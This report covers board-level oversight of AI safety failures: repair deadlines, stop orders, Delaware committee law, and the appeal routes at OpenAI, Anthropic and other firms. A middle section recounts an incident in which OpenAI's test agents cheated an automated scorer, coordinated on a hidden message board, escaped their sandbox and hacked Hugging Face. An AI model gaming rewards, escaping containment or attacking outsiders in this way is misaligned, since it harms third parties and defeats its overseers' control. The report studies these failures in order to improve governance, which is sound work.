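Finally, management may admit the failure but prefer not to fix it. This can be reasonable when the harm is small and the repair is expensive. Somebody with enough authority should sign the decision, give reasons and set a date for reconsidering it. For serious failures, only the committee should make this decision. Otherwise an engineer may accept the risk on the company's behalf by letting a test continue.

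### Choosing the deadline

The committee has to decide whether the affected work can continue during the repair, and how long the repair can take.

Comparing the expected losses from continuing and from pausing helps with the first decision. Let p be the chance that the failure causes a serious loss on any given day, L the size of that loss, and C the loss from pausing for a day. Continuing then loses pL a day on average, and it is hard to defend once pL exceeds C.

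Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. Pausing costs $200,000 a day in idle staff and computers. A break-in at another company would cost $500 million, counting the harm to the victim, and each day of testing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of one. Continuing therefore costs $500,000 a day on average, two and a half times as much as pausing, so the developer should pause the hacking tests until the fix passes its own test.

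Now suppose the same failure affects a model with millions of paying customers, and withdrawing the model would cost $20 million a day. With the same p and L, continuing still costs $500,000 a day on average, so keeping the model in service costs less. The daily chance, p, would have to exceed 1 in 25 for withdrawal to cost less.

Management needed a deadline for the second repair because the risk accumulates. If p is the daily chance of a loss, the chance of at least one loss in n days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 in 1,000 a day, that is about 3% after 30 days and 8.6% after 90. If the committee will tolerate a total risk of 1%, the deadline is 10 days away. An interim restriction that halves the daily risk would extend it to 20 days. If the engineers say they need 60, the committee would have to find a stronger restriction, pause the work, or openly accept more risk.

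Directors may disagree about what to include in L and C. L should include harm to outsiders, even though the company might never pay for all of it. OpenAI's directors may have to exclude part of C. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements behind the company's 2025 restructuring require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions, and forbid them to consider stockholders' financial interests.

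The biggest difficulty is that p is usually poorly known. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so nobody could have estimated its likelihood from earlier cases. The risk also changes as models improve and agents learn from one another. The people best placed to estimate the risk often want the work to continue.

A quiet period is weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. If nothing has gone wrong for n days and the daily risk, p, has stayed constant, the committee can be 95% confident only that p is below roughly 3/n. Thirty quiet days are compatible with a daily risk of nearly 10%. In the hacking example, pausing is worthwhile if p is above 1 in 2,500. Showing with the same confidence that p is below that threshold would take about 7,500 quiet days, or 20 years.

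When p is this uncertain, the committee can divide C by L to find the break-even chance, then ask whoever wants to continue for evidence that the real chance is lower. If they cannot provide it, the work pauses. OpenAI adopted a similar default after the attack. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, it expects on-call teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

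If L is large enough, nobody could prove that p was low enough, and this rule would stop all work. That is a good reason not to apply the rule to every imaginable risk, but it is a much weaker objection after a control has failed, because the committee can then limit the pause to work that relies on that control. Pausing can also reduce safety, and C should include that harm. For example, OpenAI uses hacking tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a long pause in those tests delays that information.

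### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had meant to isolate the test environment from the internet, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack.

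*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

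Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report. The dates when the campaign started and when Hugging Face cut off access come from Hugging Face's own report, as summarised in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date (2026) | The agents | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message, asking others for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
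| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the internal service that hosts the board | – |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the test and the message board, and on-call staff advise that stopping is not required |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the server | – |
| 5–6 July | – | OpenAI discovers the administrator-level break-in, takes the service offline and rebuilds it |
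| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | – |
| 9 July | The campaign against Hugging Face begins | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems and copy private code | Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. It stops the test and informs Hugging Face |
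| 21 July | – | OpenAI discloses its role |

Dubach counts 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's daily totals. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

### When a written finding could have changed events

There was probably nothing to record on 12 May, since OpenAI doesn't describe anyone noticing the first message at the time. The first real opportunity came around 26 May, when a team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet. If the committee had recorded a finding that day with a 30-day deadline, the fix would have been due on 25 June, one day before the agents took over the service and two weeks before the attack began. An early fix might also have produced different agents, because the ones that rebuilt the board in July had trained while the first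 board was available. However, the behaviour was new and had done no visible damage, so a committee could easily have given it a low priority.

The case was stronger on 27 June, when responders knew that agents were using the board and moving through the network. A two-week deadline alone would probably have been too slow, because it would have expired on 11 July, the day the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. An interim restriction would have helped much more. If OpenAI had paused the tests until a fix passed its check, it would not have launched the July runs that led to the attack.

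The best opportunity was between 5 and 7 July. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had gained administrator-level control, which was clearly serious. It blocked the weaknesses it had found, treated this partial fix as sufficient, and resumed testing. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. A supervised trial of the rebuilt system, checked by someone outside the team that rebuilt it, would have delayed testing by a few days but might have exposed the problem.

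A written finding could also have passed on what the June responders knew. They had identified the message board, but OpenAI says its existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response during the July repairs. If those leaders had read a finding from 27 June, they would have known they had to stop agents from coordinating as well as repair a compromised server.

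A board committee is unlikely to meet, study an incident and act within two days. To make a difference in July, it would have needed a rule already in place, such as one that keeps tests paused after any escape until a named checker approves the repair. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that would still have left a committee very little time to act, so it would still have needed the rule.

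The public record does not show what, if anything, OpenAI told its Safety and Security Committee before the attack. Not For Private Gain says it does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes. The independent investigation does not answer the question either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues list OpenAI's own investigation process as outside their scope. The available account of the 27 June decision therefore comes from OpenAI, which concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". California's lawsuit over this and other incidents, mentioned in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, may reveal more.

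### What outside assessors can find out

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, partly to meet its commitments under the Accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, and publish two reports.
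- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

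Apollo's assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees can discuss confidential matters with Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names.

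Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for those conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, also ask for time to fix problems before publication. A committee could set its own deadline within that period so that the public report can cover whether the fix worked.

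OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for oversight and dispute resolution, but a dispute still became public within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run, along with transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

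Critics had objected from the start that the terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors in September. Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

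The access is clearly narrower than Altman promised, although thezvi, who makes that criticism, still considers the work valuable. The most serious gap for a safety committee, which thezvi also points out, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could finish its work without examining a decision like the one on 27 June.

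The limits on publication should matter less to a committee, because its members are inside the company. After the monitoring review that ended in August, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary, and the committee could ask for the full report. Limits on an assessor's access are a bigger problem, because the assessor cannot tell the committee about something it never saw. The committee could ask to hear access disputes itself and to receive a list of every request that management refuses.

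The committee, which is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, would need help to use that material. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

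## Stopping work, and appealing to those who appoint the board

After a missed deadline, the fastest remedy is for the safety committee itself to stop the affected work. If the committee lacks that power, or the board reverses the committee's decision, the committee can take the failure to the full board and then to any controlling holder, meaning a person, trust or foundation that can appoint or remove most of the directors.

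### What a Delaware board can delegate

Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board can give a committee of one or more directors "all the powers and authority of the board" in managing the company. For companies incorporated since July 1996, the statute bars committees only from changing the bylaws (the company's internal rules) and from approving or recommending anything that the statute requires shareholders to approve, such as a merger.

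Neither exception covers halting a release, a training run or the internal use of a model, so a board can delegate all three.

By default, a majority of a committee's members must take part in a meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On a committee of three, two members who agree can issue a stop order by telephone. A committee of two needs both members, so either can block an order by staying away.

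The committee can also decide before the deadline. In the example of the escaped model, when it recorded the finding, it could have resolved that all internal use of the model would stop on the 31 March deadline unless the outside assessor had confirmed the fix. Members can do the same without a meeting if they all sign a written consent, which section 141 allows to take effect on a later date or event, up to 60 days ahead. Any member can withdraw consent before it takes effect. Deciding early means nobody has to assemble a majority while management is insisting that the repair is nearly finished.

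### How a board can take the power back

Section 141 does not protect a committee from a board that wants to narrow its powers, replace its members or dissolve it. *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, a guide for companies, adds that the full board can overrule what an executive committee has done. Presumably the board can also overrule a safety committee that has no other protection.

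Unless the company's own documents require more, five directors make a quorum on a board of nine, and three of those five can make a decision. Committee members should therefore attend every board meeting while a stop order is in force.

The rules are similar in Texas, where SpaceX moved its incorporation in 2024. The Texas Business Organizations Code's *Committees of Board of Directors* expressly lets a board remove a committee member when it decides that removal is in the company's best interests. Under the same section, delegating work to a committee does not relieve the board of its legal responsibility.

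A Delaware board cannot remove one of its own directors, because section 141 gives that power to the shareholders who elect directors. A director who loses a place on the safety committee therefore keeps their seat and vote on the full board.

Stronger protection has to come from something the board cannot change alone. The committee can't write a protective bylaw for itself, because no committee may change bylaws. One option is the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, which the board generally needs shareholders' approval to amend. The certificate can give some directors extra votes. If each of three committee members had three votes on safety questions, they would outvote the other six directors by nine to six. Another option is a contract with a separate organisation. OpenAI's arrangement includes such a contract.

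### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee began with very little power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its four members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. By mid-September, the board had given it wider authority, Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, had become its chair. The board made these changes in less than four months and could have reversed them just as quickly.

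That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit, contains these terms about the committee:

- **Where it sits.** It is a committee of the nonprofit's board, not of the for-profit company's board.
- **Stopping a release.** It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
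- **Approval.** A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- **Information.** The chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all meetings of its board and board committees. The chair receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information they are given.
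- **Resources.** The company must provide the staff, technology and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- **Changes.** The nonprofit must tell the Attorney General in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar commitments.

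These terms make the committee much harder to weaken than an ordinary one. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, so the company's board cannot dissolve it, and the board cannot change the contract without the nonprofit's consent. The agreement with California ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court hears disputes about it.

The rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions also helps. A director who voted against a stop order because it was costing shareholders $20 million a day would violate the company's certificate. But the director might argue that the money pays for safety research and so serves the mission, which would be hard to disprove.

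The nonprofit's board could apparently still replace the committee's members without telling the state, because advance notice is required only when the committee's authority changes. The agreement sets no minimum notice period for such a change, although it requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to give up its right to appoint the company's directors. Notice doesn't give the state the power to block a change, but the state could go to court if the nonprofit took away the committee's power to halt releases, because the agreement requires that the committee keep it.

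It is also unclear whether the committee can stop work inside the company. The agreement mentions halting releases, but the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test of an unreleased model. The committee can probably pause such tests, because it also oversees safety in "model development" and an order to pause one could count as a safety measure. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security". The 2024 board document that defines the committee's authority is not public either. Committee members can presumably read both documents, but outsiders can't tell whether an order to stop a training run would bind the company.

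### How the committee has used its power

The best public evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback.

The testimony is encouraging because it means the committee has delayed commercially important releases and management has complied. However, Kolter described requests, not orders, and nobody refused them, so the committee's power has not been tested in the most important case here, when management or the board wants to continue. The reasons for the delays are also unknown. Delaying a release is generally easier than withdrawing a model that customers already use.

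According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still dated from April 2025 as of September 2026 and did not mention that the committee could stop a deployment. An engineer who relied on the framework during an incident might not know that the committee had this option.

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed appealed to the committee and two other internal bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to keep its promises to outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let staff work openly with outside safety groups. They warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

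The public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders. They said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the researchers had violated policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The committee may have looked into the matter privately. It has good reason to, whoever is right about the dismissals, because frightened staff are less likely to tell it about the next failure.

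### Appealing to OpenAI's nonprofit

If the company's board resists, the committee can appeal to the nonprofit, which controls OpenAI. Its Class N shares give the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, or to create new shares that vote on directors.

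On paper, the appeal route is short because the committee already belongs to the nonprofit's board. But most of that board's members are also directors of the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that the nonprofit's control would be "effectively meaningless" if these directors were loyal primarily to the company. A majority that refused to act as the company's board could then hear the appeal as the nonprofit's board. The legal test would be nearly the same, since both boards must put the mission first in safety decisions.

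The agreement with California therefore gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met that deadline in September by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. According to the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, Christiano also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

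Christiano is unlikely to be a passive member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He and Kolter can now support each other, but the directors who sit on both boards can still outvote them.

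Some of those directors have potential conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The nonprofit also has a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That gives it a financial reason to prefer speed. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A committee asking the nonprofit to overrule the company would have to persuade a chair who doesn't seem to see that as the nonprofit's role.

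The company's other shareholders have a smaller role. With a two-thirds vote, shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months. They cannot remove Kolter or Christiano, who are not directors of the company.

A public listing could lead to changes in the agreement. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, it would not be surprising for the company to ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

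### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which would be the natural choice for the company's role under the Accord. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its public listing, names two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The report does not mention the committee having any power to stop a release. The board could grant that power by resolution, but because the committee has only two members, both would by default have to agree on every stop order.

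The committee would appeal next to the seven-member board, and then to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust's trustees as having no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

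A committee member could reach the trustees without a formal procedure. Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, wrote that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

The Trust cannot stop work directly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it acts through the membership of the board and cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade the four directors it elects to act, or replace them with people who would. Those four would be a majority of the seven-member board, so they could stop the work or dismiss the chief executive. Finding suitable replacements could take weeks, during which a dangerous model might keep running.

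The seven co-founders control most of the decisions that the Trust does not. Their holding company owns a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can decide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, would need the votes of two other founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders lose this control once the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

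The founders cannot choose the Trust's directors with that share, but they may be able to override the Trust with employees' help. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing, concludes that the two groups can do so together. Employees vote through another special class of shares, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely according to how many shares they have pledged to charity. Before the listing, investors held the check on the Trust, because a large enough majority of them could end the arrangement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, presents this as protection for shareholders and says that the required majority would grow over time.

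An override is reasonable protection against reckless trustees. It also means that if the Trust tried to replace directors because the chief executive had left a safety failure unfixed, the chief executive could campaign among founders and staff to block the replacements.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, criticise the Trust because its governing agreement is not public and its trustees serve one-year terms. Such terms could make it hard for a trustee to see a slow repair through. thezvi considers the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which suggests that a committee would need to explain a technical failure to the trustees very clearly.

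OpenAI's committee has the clearer power to stop a release. Anthropic offers a better route of appeal, because its trustees are a separate group from the directors who refused to act.

### When a founder controls the company

At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, Weinberg reports. SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before its June listing. If a safety committee at either company complained that the chief executive had refused to fix a problem, its final appeal inside the company would be to the same person.

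Zuckerberg could also use his votes to replace the directors who complained. Ordinary shareholders have little chance of helping them, because they cannot win a vote he opposes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, another Reuters article, reports that Meta resisted shareholder proposals on child safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

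One advantage of founder control is that Zuckerberg or Musk could halt a release in an afternoon without persuading a trust, a nonprofit or a divided board. The committee's best chance may therefore be to take the evidence directly to the founder before positions harden, since a subordinate may have let the deadline pass without telling the founder how serious the failure was.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes and sit on the board, but neither is chief executive. A committee in dispute with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could appeal to the two founders, who can replace him and may not have taken part in his decision. Nvidia has no controlling shareholder, so its committee could appeal only to the board and then to shareholders in general.

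| Developer | Who can appoint or remove most directors | Might they have already declined to act? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | Yes, since most of its members are also directors of the company |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Probably not, but founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes, as chief executive |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Yes, as chief executive |
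| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Possibly, as directors |
| Nvidia | Shareholders at large | Unlikely, but there is no single holder to approach |

A founder can agree in advance to accept an outsider's decision. Meta did this for content moderation when it set up its Oversight Board, whose rulings on whether to remove or restore particular posts bind the company. Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, count more than 200 decisions and over 300 non-binding recommendations, about three quarters of which Meta has adopted at least in part. They urge AI companies to create similar bodies, with funding the company cannot withdraw and members it can remove only for cause.

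An outside body that could order work to stop would give a safety committee somewhere independent to appeal. Meta's record of obeying its Oversight Board is weak evidence that a founder would obey such an order, because restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while stopping a major model could cost millions of dollars a day.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had the legal right to do so. OpenAI was then worth more than $80 billion, but its nonprofit board had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, and investors had no vote on who ran the company.

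Altman's dismissal lasted five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, along with venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. OpenAI reinstated Altman, and two of the three outside directors who had dismissed him resigned.

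The board could remove the chief executive, but it could not run an AI company without employees or money. It had also given staff very little evidence to weigh against the risk to their jobs and savings. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. The episode therefore does not show how staff would react to a documented safety failure.

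A stop order should be easier to defend. It leaves everyone employed, covers only some of the company's work, and ends when the fix passes its test. A written finding would also give staff the explanation they lacked in 2023. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees have signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many might support the order. But employees' shares are now worth far more, and a long halt just before a public listing could cost them a great deal.

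After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. A spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a similar crisis was still possible. Her view has become more persuasive because the Trust, which elected one of Anthropic's five directors in 2023, now elects a majority, and that majority could dismiss the chief executive.

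### Choosing a step, and recognising a failed appeal

A committee with the power to stop work should normally use it before appealing, because the risk continues while the board deliberates. It should stop only as much work as is needed to contain the danger. A board is much more likely to accept a pause in hacking tests that costs $200,000 a day than the withdrawal of a product that earns $20 million a day. The order should state the conditions for lifting it and go to the full board the same day, so that directors don't first hear about it from an executive who opposes it.

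A committee without that power should ask the board to vote on a specific resolution, such as "no internal use of this model until the assessor confirms the fix". A vote puts each director's position in the minutes, whereas directors in a general discussion can express concern and postpone the decision. The committee should also ask for a special meeting within days, because a board that meets only quarterly could otherwise leave the danger in place for another three months.

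The committee can inform a trust or nonprofit while the board is still deciding, because replacing directors is slow. Directors normally have to keep board business confidential, so it helps if the company's governance documents already permit the disclosure. If the controlling holder is the chief executive, a private conversation may work better than a formal appeal, but the committee should follow it with a written record.

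Losing a vote does not always mean that the appeal has failed. The board may have had good evidence that the finding was wrong, or may have accepted a small risk openly and for stated reasons. The following are better signs of failure:

- The board rejects or reverses a stop order without evidence of a fix or a reasoned, signed decision to accept the risk.
- The date the committee set for an answer passes without one.
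- Staff restart the work while the stop order is still in force.
- The board narrows the committee's powers or replaces its members before dealing with the finding.
- Management stops giving the committee or the outside assessor the information they need to check the repair.
- The controlling holder refuses to act, or is the person who already refused.

Any one of these signs can justify going outside the company, although a missed date may deserve one short, final extension if the board is clearly working on the problem. The committee should record each sign, its date and who made the decision. An investor or regulator will probably ask first whether the directors tried to fix the problem internally.

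## Directors' liability for ignoring a known failure

Shareholders can sue directors who knowingly leave a safety failure unfixed. In Delaware, the claim is that the directors breached their duty of oversight. Such a suit takes years, so it cannot stop a dangerous model in time. A safety committee can make better use of the risk of a suit by warning the other directors about it before they vote.

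### The duty of oversight

The duty dates from a 1996 case against the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about the state's corporations, reasoned that directors must try in good faith to make sure that news of legal violations reaches them. The state's Supreme Court adopted that reasoning in 2006 in *Stone v. Ritter*, a suit against a bank's directors, and separated two kinds of breach:

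- The directors never set up any system for bringing serious risks to the board's attention.
- The directors had such a system but consciously failed to oversee it. Later cases apply this to boards that ignore a clear warning, which lawyers call a red flag.

Both are breaches of the duty of loyalty, not the duty of care. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but they cannot excuse disloyalty. However, shareholders have to prove bad faith. Even gross negligence is not enough, because the directors must have known that they were not doing their job.

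The Delaware Supreme Court applied the first branch to product safety in 2019. Blue Bell, a large US ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and a total recall nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). A lower court dismissed a shareholder's suit because Blue Bell did have food safety controls, even if they had worked badly. Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reversed the dismissal for a unanimous court because the controls operated only below board level. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that, according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no process of its own for dealing with food safety.

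A developer whose safety committee meets regularly and reports to the board has probably satisfied the first branch. Once a deadline has passed, the second branch is what matters. Shareholders usually struggle to show what directors knew, and a dated finding provides that evidence. If the minutes show that the whole board received the finding about the escaped model in March and heard in April that nobody had produced the agreed proof, no director can credibly claim not to have known.

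Officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must report red flags in their own area to the board. A head of research who hid a missed deadline for fixing a safety failure from the directors could therefore be liable even if the directors were not.

### The Boeing 737 MAX case

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed five months later. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. Boeing put its losses at more than $20 billion.

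New York State's pension fund and a Colorado fund for police and firefighters sued Boeing's directors and officers. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss the subject, and had no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to it. According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by one of the funds' law firms, the complaint said a culture of financial engineering had replaced Boeing's culture of safety engineering, and accused the board of ignoring the warning from the first 737 MAX crash.

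In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery allowed both branches of the claim against the directors to proceed but dismissed the claim against the officers. The directors said in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that Zurn had ruled on a "partial record" and that the full record would support them. No court decided whether they were right, because the parties settled two months later.

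The funds' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, assessed the case at the settlement hearing, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). He thought it would have been very difficult to prove that bad faith before the first crash had caused it. The stronger claim was that, between the two crashes, directors should have recognised the need for more oversight and for grounding the aircraft. That is encouraging for a committee with a written finding, which would also be complaining about what directors did after a warning. But Friedlander also said that this claim would have recovered far less than Boeing's total losses, because much of the damage came from a defect that already existed.

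Boeing's directors settled the derivative lawsuit for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021) explains that the directors' insurers would pay this amount, less legal fees, to Boeing, and that individual shareholders would receive nothing directly. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the fees could be up to $29.7 million, which would leave Boeing with at least $207.8 million, about 1% of its losses.

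The directors paid none of the settlement themselves. Boeing's directors and officers had access to $550 million of insurance, $270 million of which covered only them. Friedlander told the court that demanding even a symbolic payment from an individual would have ruled out a settlement funded by the insurers. A director weighing a stop order therefore has more reason to fear years of litigation and a damaged reputation than personal financial loss.

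Boeing also had to change how it oversaw safety. The main changes were:

- At least three directors must have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight, and Boeing had to add one more such director.
- The chief safety and compliance officers must report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, which Boeing had created after the crashes.
- The same person may not be both chief executive and chair of the board.
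- For at least five years, an ombudsperson would hear concerns from employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
- Boeing must publish annual reports on its safety improvements.

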